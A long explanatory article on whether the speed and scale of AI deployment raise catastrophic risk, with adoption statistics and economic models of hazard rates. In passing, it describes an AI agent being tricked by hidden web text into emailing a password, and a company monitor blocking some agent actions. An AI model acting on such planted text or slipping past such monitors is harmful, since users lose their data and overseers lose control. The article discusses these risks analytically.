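# Does rapid AI deployment itself raise catastrophic risk?

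## What the question asks, and how fast AI is being deployed

AI deployment means putting an AI system to real use, whether by the public, by firms and governments, or inside the laboratory that built it. Diffusion is the spread of a deployed technology through firms, governments and daily life. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, both have happened so quickly that researchers, executives and politicians now argue over whether the speed is itself dangerous. Some of the worry is about particular defects, which engineers can usually repair. A harder question is whether the speed and scale of deployment could raise the chance of a catastrophe even if the systems were no worse than they are today.

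### Capability, pace, scale and flaws

People who argue about this question often conflate four things. Capability is what a system can do. Pace is how quickly people put new capabilities to use. Scale is how many copies of AI systems are running at one time, and how many users and connected systems depend on them. A flaw is a specific defect, repairable in principle, that can cause a failure or that an attacker can exploit.

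OpenAI's personal AI agents, called dots, illustrate capabilities, pace, scale and flaws. An AI agent uses tools to take actions over many steps, rather than only answering questions. A dot's capabilities include signing in to websites with the user's permission and paying for purchases that the user confirms, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). As for pace, OpenAI introduced dots on its more expensive plans in September 2026 and had opened them to the $20-a-month plan by 2 December. Scale is the number of dots running at once and the mailboxes and accounts connected to them. A hypothetical flaw would be a weakness that lets hidden text on a web page trick a dot into emailing a password to someone else.

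Any of these can change without the others. For example, capability can grow faster than the pace of deployment. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a paper by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. In it, Anthropic pointed out that even an AI able to design its own successors would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use, and could not hold elections sooner than a constitution allows.

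Wider deployment can cause more failures even when the underlying flaw stays the same. Anthropic runs an automatic monitor over the agents that do its own research and engineering. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that in August 2026 the monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 that month. With twice as many agents running on the same model, it would have blocked about 42,000. The blocked actions were not necessarily dangerous, so these figures don't count near-disasters, but running more agents would multiply serious failures in the same way.

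### Catastrophe, accident, misuse and structure

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of essential systems across countries. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, distinguishes the two by whether humanity can recover. It classes a risk as catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and spreads widely, but leaves people able to rebuild; its historical examples include the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. Because the threshold counts people affected rather than people killed, a long failure of power and payments across many countries might qualify with far fewer deaths than the 1918 influenza caused. The distinction matters for arguments about pace because people who survive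 a catastrophe can slow deployment afterwards, while an existential catastrophe would leave no such chance.

Analysts long divided the causes of AI harm into misuse, where a person uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the last link in a causal chain, the culprit or the malfunction, when the chain is often much longer. They proposed adding structural risk, which comes from how a technology changes incentives and surroundings rather than from a single accident or attacker.

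Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one well-known interpretation, the interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis in which most decisions were defensive into a general war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Speed mattered because the timetables left governments no time to wait. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example is more useful for explaining the concept than as evidence for it.

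Zwetsloot and Dafoe also suggest recognising a structural risk by asking whether the risk would have been lower if one person had behaved differently. Deterring an attacker reduces a misuse risk and a more patient engineer reduces an accident risk, but a structural risk stays roughly the same whichever single person changes their conduct. Their gravest example concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might feel pressed to strike early in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI weapons. They said it remained to be seen how plausible this scenario was.

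In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a LessWrong post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah criticised the label "structural". He remarked that people do assign blame for accidents with products, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" sounds as if no person or organisation was in the wrong. That worry is fair for haste in particular, because a company that ships too early because its rivals are shipping is responding to an incentive but also making a choice. Grey and Segerie avoid the problem by treating competitive races as an amplifier that makes misuse, misaligned systems and social disruption more likely and more severe, rather than as a separate category of risk, and the pace of deployment fits that treatment well.

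### A test for speed itself

A thought experiment can separate the effect of speed from the effect of flaws. Suppose the AI systems and their rate of flaws stay the same, but people deploy them twice as fast or make twice as many deployments. If this raises the total chance of catastrophe by more than the benefits of arriving sooner lower it, speed or scale adds risk of its own.

To illustrate the test, suppose that each deployment has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a catastrophe, independently of all the others. With 100,000 deployments, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5%. With 200,000 it is about 18%. The risk nearly doubles even though every system is as reliable as before. Doubling the pace, however, might only make the same 200,000 deployments happen earlier. In that case, it adds to the total risk only if something else depends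 on speed, such as how long people have to notice one failure before the next.

The sum should include the benefits because AI might also prevent catastrophes, for example by speeding up vaccine research or the repair of insecure software. To compare risks at different dates, analysts use the hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has yet happened. Adding up the hazard rate over all time gives the cumulative risk. The larger the cumulative risk, the lower the chance of never having a catastrophe. The test is about this total, which can fall even if the risk rises in a particular year.

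Nobody can run the experiment, because there is only one world. The test is also hard to apply because a fast pace usually causes harm through some flaw. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

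The disabled brake was clearly a flaw, and someone could have fixed it in moments by switching it back on. But the pressure that led to its being disabled would have remained, and could have led to other shortcuts. A test that holds the rate of flaws fixed misses this route to harm, because haste did its damage here by raising that rate. The test therefore needs two runs, one with the flaw rate fixed and one in which hurry can change it. The first isolates the effect of speed and scale when the systems themselves are unchanged. The second is closer to how companies behave, but it separates the effects of pace and flaws less cleanly. The arithmetic above also has a limit. If deployments had no chance of failure, adding more of them would cause no failures, and only harms of the railway kind, in which everything works as designed, could still arise.

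### How fast deployment is moving

The public has taken up AI very fast. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, tabulates OpenAI's disclosures of ChatGPT's weekly users: 100 million in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025, 800 million that October and more than 900 million in February 2026. ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users in August 2026 and reached 1.2 billion by late September, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. By these counts, which are all OpenAI's own, proportional growth has slowed. Weekly use doubled in the eight months to October 2025, then took about another year to grow by half. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI still put the number at more than 1.2 billion, with over 100 million people paying.

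Ordinary firms have moved much more slowly. The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied, a consultancy, reproduces the results for all US firms with employees in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In mid-November 2025, 17.3% of these firms had used AI in some business function during the previous two weeks. The share rose to 21.8% in late July 2026, 24.6% in early October and 25.0% at the start of November.

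Comparisons across that series need care because the Bureau changed the survey's wording twice. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services"; it then asked about AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that about 12% of firms with 250 or more employees answered yes in September 2025 and about 30% by February 2026, but an unknown part of that rise is due to the new wording. In October 2026, under an order from President Trump, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the questionnaire. The share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first round after that change, though IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* notes that nobody has shown the new name to be the cause.

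AI use rose steadily between those two breaks, as firms had expected. The US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use at 17% to 20% of businesses from December 2025 to early May 2026, with 20% to 23% expecting to use AI within six months. By late June, use was at 21.7%.

Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. In an average of six surveys up to early October 2026, 40.7% of US firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against 23.3% of those with one to four. Across the rich countries of the OECD in 2025, 52% of large enterprises used AI, compared with 20% of all enterprises with ten or more employees, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). Because large firms employ more people, the share of firms using AI understates the share of workers employed at such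 firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a paper based on a special supplement to the Census survey, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the turn of the year accounted for 32% of employment.

However, a firm can count as an adopter while using AI very little. In the same paper, 57% of the adopting firms used it in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The reported adoption rate can therefore be 25% or 69%, depending on who is asked and how, and neither figure means that firms have come to depend on AI.

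AI agents, which take actions as well as give advice, have spread even less widely. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* reported on a non-random sample of small-business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. In 2026, 86% of them used AI, but only 18% used agents. Software engineering is the exception. It made up nearly half of agents' tool use through Anthropic's public interface, according to a company study covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

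That exception includes the AI laboratories themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, according to Mint. The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's internal data that autumn and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings.

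From February to August 2026, the share of US firms using AI rose by about five percentage points. Anthropic estimates that, over the same six months, the share of its AI research that Claude led under human supervision rose from under 1% to 26%. These figures measure different things, and one AI company doesn't represent the whole economy, but no plausible correction would make the two rates similar. Deployment has been rapid for chatbots among the public and for agents inside at least one leading laboratory, but not yet at the average firm, let alone the average hospital ward or power station.

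Deployment may speed up where it has been slow. Mediasat reported that OpenAI has switched dots on by default in ChatGPT's Enterprise workspaces. A firm that already pays for the software can therefore get agents without separately deciding to adopt them.

### Three broad answers

One camp holds that the speed and scale of deployment add risk of their own. Its arguments use four terms. Irreversibility means being unable to return to the old way of working once people discover the harm. Common-mode failure means many systems failing together because they share a component or a cause. Tight coupling means that links between parts are so fast and direct that a fault spreads before people can step in. The adaptation buffer is the time defenders have to prepare between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, and rapid deployment may shorten it.

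A second camp holds that the risk depends only on a system's flaws and capabilities. On this view, a safe system remains safe however many copies are deployed, while a single deployment of a sufficiently dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe. A third camp holds that rapid deployment lowers risk because it brings experience and defences sooner, and because delay can create an overhang, a stock of unused capability or computing power that someone could later release suddenly.

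The sides in the public dispute of September 2026 did not match these positions, partly because the dispute was mainly about how fast companies should develop AI, not how fast everyone else should use it. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both urged slower development but disagreed about how to achieve it, and that Trump dismissed fears about the technology's risks as "a hoax".

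*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looks for the sources of such disputes by using language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. One of its comparisons is between the computer scientist Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so that no single actor gains a lasting advantage, and he expects countermeasures to follow as they have for earlier technologies. This is a version of the view that speed lowers risk. Yampolskiy argues that permanently controlling a superintelligent system would require complex software that stays free of bugs for a century or more, and that an existential failure allows no second attempt. His argument would apply at almost any pace of deployment, which puts him closer to those who look only at flaws and capabilities. The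 two men agree on the present state of the technology but disagree about how fast new capabilities will come and whether people could recover from the failures.

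## When speed changes the total risk and when it only changes the date

Making the same 200,000 deployments in half the time may change only the date of a catastrophe, not its probability. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) built a small mathematical model of technology and human survival that separates the cases in which speed raises or lowers the total risk from those in which it changes only the date. The model concerns technology in general, from nuclear weapons to vaccines, so applying it to AI deployment is an interpretation.

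### From a hazard rate to a chance of survival

The catastrophe in the model is existential, so it can happen only once. The chance of never having it follows from the cumulative risk, X:

survival = e^(−X), where X = ∫ (hazard rate) dt

The probability of surviving without a catastrophe is e^(−X), where X is the cumulative risk and e is about 2.718. The exponential comes from multiplying together the chances of surviving each period. For example, a world that faces a 1% chance of catastrophe in each of ten years survives all ten with probability 0.99^10, or 90.4%. Its cumulative risk is about 0.10, and e^(−0.10) is 90.5%. X is close to the probability of catastrophe when it is small, but it isn't a probability and can be larger than one. An X of 1 means a 37% chance of survival, and an X of 3 means a 5% chance.

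A constant hazard rate, however low, makes catastrophe certain eventually. At 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving the next century but less than a 1% chance of surviving the next 5,000 years. Long-term survival requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. The sum is finite if the rate shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of years from now, but grows without limit if the rate shrinks only in proportion to 1/t.

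### Risk from the level of technology

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk. Nuclear arsenals fit the description fairly well, because they are dangerous every year they exist, whether or not anyone develops new technology.

Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the hazard rate at that level, and dA/dt the speed at which technology advances. Crossing a small step dA takes a time of dA divided by the speed. Substituting this for dt turns the sum over time into a sum over levels of technology:

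X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

Speed is now in the denominator, so faster progress means less time at each dangerous level and a lower X. For example, a stretch of development that takes 20 years at a hazard rate of 0.5% a year adds 0.10 to X. At double the speed, it takes ten years and adds 0.05, and the chance of a catastrophe during that stretch falls from 9.5% to 4.9%.

This holds even if the next levels are more dangerous than the present one. People living through the acceleration would see the hazard rate climb sooner and might reasonably think speed was making the world less safe, but the dangerous period would also end sooner. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain and a temporary acceleration makes no difference. A permanent acceleration might make survival possible by making X finite instead of infinite.

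Stopping is the worst choice under these assumptions because it keeps the hazard rate at its current level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if such shocks kept happening, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

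Two qualifications apply even here. First, if technology jumps ahead and then drops back to its old path, the world doesn't leave the dangerous levels any earlier. It has only spent some time at a different level, which may be a worse one. A wave of AI adoption that organisations later reverse would be a change of this kind. Second, X covers all future time, and in the slides for a talk on *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) the two economists accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow down. Somebody who cares mainly about the next 30 years may not want the dangerous levels to arrive in that period, even if arriving early lowers the total risk.

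### Risk from introducing something new

Other dangers come from the act of introducing a technology and would vanish if introductions stopped. The slides call this transition risk and give as examples a frontier virology laboratory and the building of an AI "with unknown but immediate impact". Without any policy response, the hazard rate is

hazard rate = c · A^α · (dA/dt)^ζ

The constant c sets the overall amount of danger. A is again the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed of its advance. If the exponent α (alpha) is positive, advanced technologies are more dangerous to introduce than simple ones, so each step of the same size carries more risk than the one before. The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how strongly the hazard rate responds to speed. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard rate, and if ζ is 0, speed has no effect and the formula describes state risk.

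Doubling the speed also halves the time spent crossing each level. The same substitution as before takes account of this:

X = ∫ c · A^α · (dA/dt)^ζ dt = ∫ c · A^α · (dA/dt)^(ζ−1) dA

Faster development takes less time to cover the same stretch, which cancels one power of the speed and reduces the exponent from ζ to ζ − 1. Acceleration therefore lowers X if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. Doubling the speed throughout multiplies X by 2^(ζ−1). The table shows this effect for a stretch of development where X is 0.10 at the original speed, which corresponds to a 9.5% chance of catastrophe.

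| ζ | Hazard rate at double speed | X at double speed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 0.07 | 6.8% |
| 1 | 2 times as high | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as high | 0.14 | 13.2% |

The yearly hazard rate rises in every row except ζ = 0. A rise in yearly risk during fast deployment is therefore weak evidence about total risk, because total risk can fall at the same time.

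The economist Charles Jones used the case of ζ = 1 in a 2016 model that he compared to Russian roulette, and again in a 2024 model of AI risk. Each pull of the trigger is equally dangerous whenever it happens. Ten pulls with a 1% risk each leave a 90.4% chance of survival whether they take an hour or a decade, while stopping after five raises that chance to 95.1%. In Jones's models, it can therefore be best to halt technology at some level, but how fast it reaches that level doesn't directly affect the cumulative risk. The 200,000 independent deployments also fit this case, since each has the same chance of failure whatever the others are doing.

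ζ can be below 1 only if simultaneous introductions share some of their danger. For example, if most of the risk from a hazardous laboratory comes from keeping it open at all, running its experiments at the same time and closing it sooner lowers the total risk.

ζ could exceed 1 if AI systems interact with each other. Suppose that any two systems introduced in the same month have a small chance of combining badly. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so introducing ten a month for a year creates 540 risky pairs. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, so introducing the same 120 systems at 20 a month for half a year creates 1,140. Doubling the pace slightly more than doubles the total risk, which corresponds to a ζ of about 2.

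Haste can have the same effect without any interaction between systems. If doubling the pace halves the time for testing, and this makes each introduction more dangerous, the hazard rate more than doubles. Uber's disabled emergency brake was a small example of haste making a system worse. The formula uses ζ for both effects, which simplifies the mathematics but hides a practical difference. More testing would help with the dangers of haste but might do little about systems that fail only in combination.

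Most technologies presumably carry both state risk and transition risk. The revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". It adds that this rate can also be finite, in a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026) by the business newsletter 2PM. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth adds transition risk while it reduces state risk, and at some speed the two effects balance.

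For example, a stretch of development might carry 0.05 of state risk and 0.05 of transition risk at today's speed, with ζ at 1.5. If v is the speed as a multiple of today's, then X = 0.05/v + 0.05·v^0.5. X is 0.10 at today's speed and 0.135 at half that speed. Its minimum, about 0.094, comes at roughly 1.6 times today's speed. At four times today's speed, X is 0.113, which is worse than not accelerating.

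2PM nevertheless says that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure". That is a fair summary of pure state risk, but it doesn't follow from the passage the newsletter quotes. In the example, either advocates of acceleration or advocates of delay could be right, depending on which side of 1.6 the world is on, and nobody has measured the quantities needed to find out.

### Safeguards that run on their own clock

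The argument about state risk has a weak point that Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out themselves. It works only if everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together. They give a counterexample in which technology can accelerate but protection can't, because protection improves with the calendar. Laws, treaties and professional habits might behave roughly like this. In the counterexample,

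hazard rate = k · A · (1+t)^−2, with A = (1+t)^m

where t is the time in years. Technology starts at a level of 1, and m determines how fast it advances. More advanced technology is always more dangerous, while the factor (1+t)^−2 represents safeguards that improve at a fixed rate. The constant k sets the scale. The economists leave it out, which amounts to setting it at 1, but a value of 0.01 gives more familiar numbers.

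Combining the two expressions gives a hazard rate of k·(1+t)^(m−2). If m is below 1, the total hazard over all time is X = k/(1−m). With k at 0.01, X is 0.02 when m is 0.5, and the chance of survival is 98%. When m is 0.9, X is 0.10 and the chance of survival is 90%. When m is 0.99, the chance falls to 37%. If m is 1 or more, X is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

Faster technology is more dangerous here because safeguards have less time to develop before it arrives. At m = 0.5, technology takes 99 years to reach a level of 10, and by then safeguards have cut the danger by a factor of 10,000. At m = 0.9, it takes only about 12 years, and safeguards have cut the danger by a factor of about 170. The faster technology moves past that level about 14 times as fast, which reduces the risk, as it did with pure state risk. But the hazard rate on arrival is about 60 times as high,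 so passing the level carries roughly four times as much risk.

The drop to zero at m = 1 is less alarming than it sounds, because it refers to an infinite future. X grows so slowly at that point that humanity would still have an 87% chance of lasting a million years. The first hundred years are a better guide for decisions made now. Over that period, the chance of catastrophe still rises with speed, from 1.8% at m = 0.5 to 3.6% at m = 0.9, 4.5% at m = 1 and 16.6% at m = 1.5.

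Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies a similar idea to the companies building the most advanced AI. In Gan's model the hazard rate is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

State hazard is the monthly danger of having a system of a given capability in operation. Step hazard is the danger of each advance to a stronger system, and it corresponds to ζ = 1. The stock of safety knowledge, S, reduces both. Without S, slowing down could only raise the total risk, because it would add months of state hazard and leave the total step hazard unchanged. But safety research takes time, so a delay also lets S grow before the more dangerous systems arrive.

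The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, judges that an 18-month run from automated software engineering to AI better than top experts at nearly every cognitive task would carry a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan's numerical scenario starts from this estimate, which corresponds to an X of 1.386. In the scenario, a year's pause at the start, with safety research continuing, adds only 0.018 to X because the first systems are not very dangerous. The knowledge gained during the pause cuts the later part of X from 1.386 to 0.493. The total is about 0.51, or a 40% chance of catastrophe.

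The 40% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project about a regime in which outside assessors cap each company's risk. Gan set the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured, so that a year's pause would reproduce that figure. Surveys of AI researchers give far lower median estimates of the overall danger, between 5% and 10% by Gan's account. The scenario still shows why the date of a delay matters. Just before the end of the run, state hazard alone would be about 0.6 a month, so waiting then would expose people to a great deal of danger to protect the last short stretch of development.

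### Wealth and the Kuznets curve of risk

Nobody in the models described so far reacts to the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a planner to their models who can give up some consumption for safety. If A is now the most that people could consume, people actually consume A·x, where the planner chooses x between 0 and 1. The hazard rate is proportional to A^α·x^β. An x of 1 means no sacrifice, and a lower x might represent a ban on a dangerous process or money spent on detecting pandemics. The higher the exponent β (beta), the more a given sacrifice lowers the hazard rate.

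A wealth effect makes the planner more careful over time. A poor society gains a lot from extra consumption and has less to lose, so at first the planner sets x at 1 and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people get richer, further increases in consumption matter less to them and staying alive matters more. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner starts to sacrifice consumption for safety, and the hazard rate can start to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the environmental Kuznets curve, on which pollution first grows and then shrinks as a country develops.

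Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the last. The model gives humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. The economists use 1.5, a typical value in macroeconomics.

With such a planner, acceleration lowers state risk by shortening the dangerous period and by making the future more valuable, which gives the planner a reason to be more careful today. The benefit is modest. In a simulation that begins in 1949, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year at present and starts to fall around 2049, and the chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The economists chose some of the inputs to make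 the graph clear, so these figures are illustrations rather than forecasts.

The planner's response can also change the result for transition risk. Once the planner has begun to make sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers X whenever ζ is below 1 + β/(γ−1), instead of below 1. With the simulation's β of 2 and γ of 1.5, the threshold is 5. Even introductions that compound quite strongly would then be safer in quick succession. This surprising conclusion rests on two conditions that may well fail.

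The first condition is that mitigation has already begun. Until it has, the threshold stays at 1. The second is that one safety effort covers many introductions at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for pathogens, which protects against every relevant biological experiment under way at the time. Laboratory safety equipment does not work this way, because each laboratory needs its own. AI safeguards include both kinds. An automatic monitor can watch all of a company's agents, although its computing costs grow with the number of agents. An expert who has to review each deployment separately soon runs out of time.

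### How far the good-policy assumption holds

The economists also use the Kuznets curve to answer the philosopher David Thorstad. Many writers claim that humanity is passing through a unique "time of perils", after which it will be safe, and Thorstad objected that they had mostly asserted this without a strong defence. He also criticised an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. Harris (2023) explains in *Summary* that this version tied risk to how much people consume, although the growth of technology is a more plausible source of the worst risks. The 2024 version makes the hazard rate depend on technology, and the economists believe it survives Thorstad's criticism. It does answer the point about consumption, but it gives a reason to expect a safer future only if policy responds roughly as the planner would.

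There are good reasons to doubt that, because a society can grow richer for a long time without becoming careful. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, though they think this probably greatly understates the relevant effort because it omits the cost of regulation and any spending aimed mainly at smaller disasters. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little about existential risk even by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no special concern for distant generations.

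The planner also acts for the whole world, while real governments and companies have rivals. A world with one planner would have no reason to keep nuclear arsenals, yet rich countries have kept theirs for decades because they fear one another. Wealth does little to remove that fear. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that the Kuznets curve may fail for AI because countries and firms don't coordinate, or because an AI's values become fixed before anyone recognises the danger. In that last case, people would become rich enough to pay for safety only after the AI's values could no longer be changed.

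The results also depend on the form of the equations. The model holds the exponents α, β and ζ constant, but in reality they could change with each new technology. The order in which particular inventions arrive, and the strength of the institutions that receive them, might matter more than any smooth average. So the model is good for showing which assumptions lead to which conclusions, but much less useful as evidence that acceleration is safe.

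Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more optimistic. They hold that concern for survival should usually favour faster technological progress, and that slowing down helps only if policy failures are severe and lasting. But they also accept that bad policy could overturn their result, that acceleration could raise or lower transition risk, and that their paper gives no reason to oppose regulating the use of risky technologies. One of their main reasons for favouring growth is that it brings strict regulation sooner.

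### What carries over to AI deployment

Some readers have taken the model as an argument about AI in particular. The newsletter post *AI acceleration*, whose subtitle calls acceleration "the solution to AI risk", presents the paper under a heading about why faster may be safer. The model covers technology in general, so applying it to AI deployment requires treating A as a measure of how much people use AI. This reading has some basis, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe transition risk as coming from "discovering and deploying new technologies", and an invention that nobody uses does little direct harm.

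But the favourable result for state risk requires a balanced acceleration, in which vaccines, detection methods and everything else relevant to survival speed up along with the dangerous inventions. Faster AI deployment advances one technology ahead of many others. AI might speed up those others too, which would make the acceleration closer to balanced. If it doesn't, the counterexample with the calendar fits better. An alternative to changing the overall speed is differential technological development, advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of it could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

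The wealth effect also applies poorly to AI, at least for now. It requires people to become richer, but most of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect of AI on productivity. If deployment creates new dangers before it raises incomes much, people won't yet have more to spend on safety.

On this reading of the model, faster deployment adds to the total risk under either of two conditions. The first is that doubling the pace more than doubles the hazard rate, whether because systems introduced at the same time interact or because hurry makes each of them worse. The second is that safeguards take a fixed time to develop, regardless of the pace of deployment. Discovering a technology's harms, the subject of Acemoglu and Lensman's model of adoption, may take a certain number of years however many people use it, and so may passing a law or replacing old equipment in a hospital.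 If neither condition holds, deploying the same systems sooner brings the risk forward or reduces it.

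## Adopting AI before its harms are known

If it takes a fixed number of years to discover a new technology's harms, faster adoption means that more of the economy will be using it by then. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) modeled how fast a society should adopt a technology whose harms are not yet known. They had generative AI in mind.

### A threshold for each sector

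In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses. They call this a disaster, though their examples, such as disinformation, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks, could fall well short of a catastrophe. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, and each year without one makes people more confident that none is coming.

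If a disaster happens, every sector that has adopted the new technology suffers damage, and a share η (eta) of those sectors can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to stop using chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harm learning.

Faster adoption increases the number of sectors that the disaster damages, but it does not affect whether or when the disaster happens. The number of sectors matters for catastrophic risk because lasting damage in most of them could be a breakdown of essential systems, while damage in only one may be a setback.

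A planner acting for the whole society should adopt the new technology in a sector only if the sector's potential damage is below a threshold, L:

(L − α) ÷ (ρ − g_N) = (α − e^(−q)) ÷ (μλη) − e^(−q) ÷ (ρ − g_O)

Some of these letters had other meanings in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. The values come from Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L | highest damage at which a sector should adopt, as a multiple of its output | sectors range evenly from 1 to 5 |
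| α | how well the new technology suits a sector | 1 |
| q | logarithm of the new technology's quality divided by the old one's | 0 at first, then rises by 0.006 a year |
| μ | current belief that a disaster is coming | 20% at first |
| λ | yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is one | 5%, an average wait of 20 years |
| η | chance that an adopter can't switch back | 50% |
| ρ | discount rate, by which people value the future less than the present | 4% |
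| g_O, g_N | yearly growth of the old and new technologies | 2% and 2.6% |

On the right-hand side, e^(−q) is the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's, so α − e^(−q) is what a sector gains each year by switching. The product μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster happens and leaves the sector stuck. Dividing the gain by this chance gives the largest loss that the gain can justify. The last term subtracts the old technology's output, which a stuck sector gives up for good.

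On the left, L − α is the yearly loss from a stuck sector, net of what it still produces. Dividing by ρ − g_N gives the present value of this growing loss. At 2.6% growth, the present value is about 71 times the first year's loss.

By year 30, for example, belief in a disaster has fallen from 20% to 5.3%, and the old technology is 83.5% as good as the new one. The first term on the right is 0.165 ÷ (0.053 × 0.05 × 0.5), or about 125, and the second is 0.835 ÷ 0.02, or about 42. Multiplying the difference by 0.014 gives 1.16, so L is 2.16. Damages are spread evenly from 1 to 5, so 29% of sectors are below the threshold. The other figures in the table below are calculated from the same formula, because Acemoglu and Lensman show the results only as curves.

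| Year | Belief that a disaster is coming | Optimal adoption at 2.6% growth | Optimal adoption at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |

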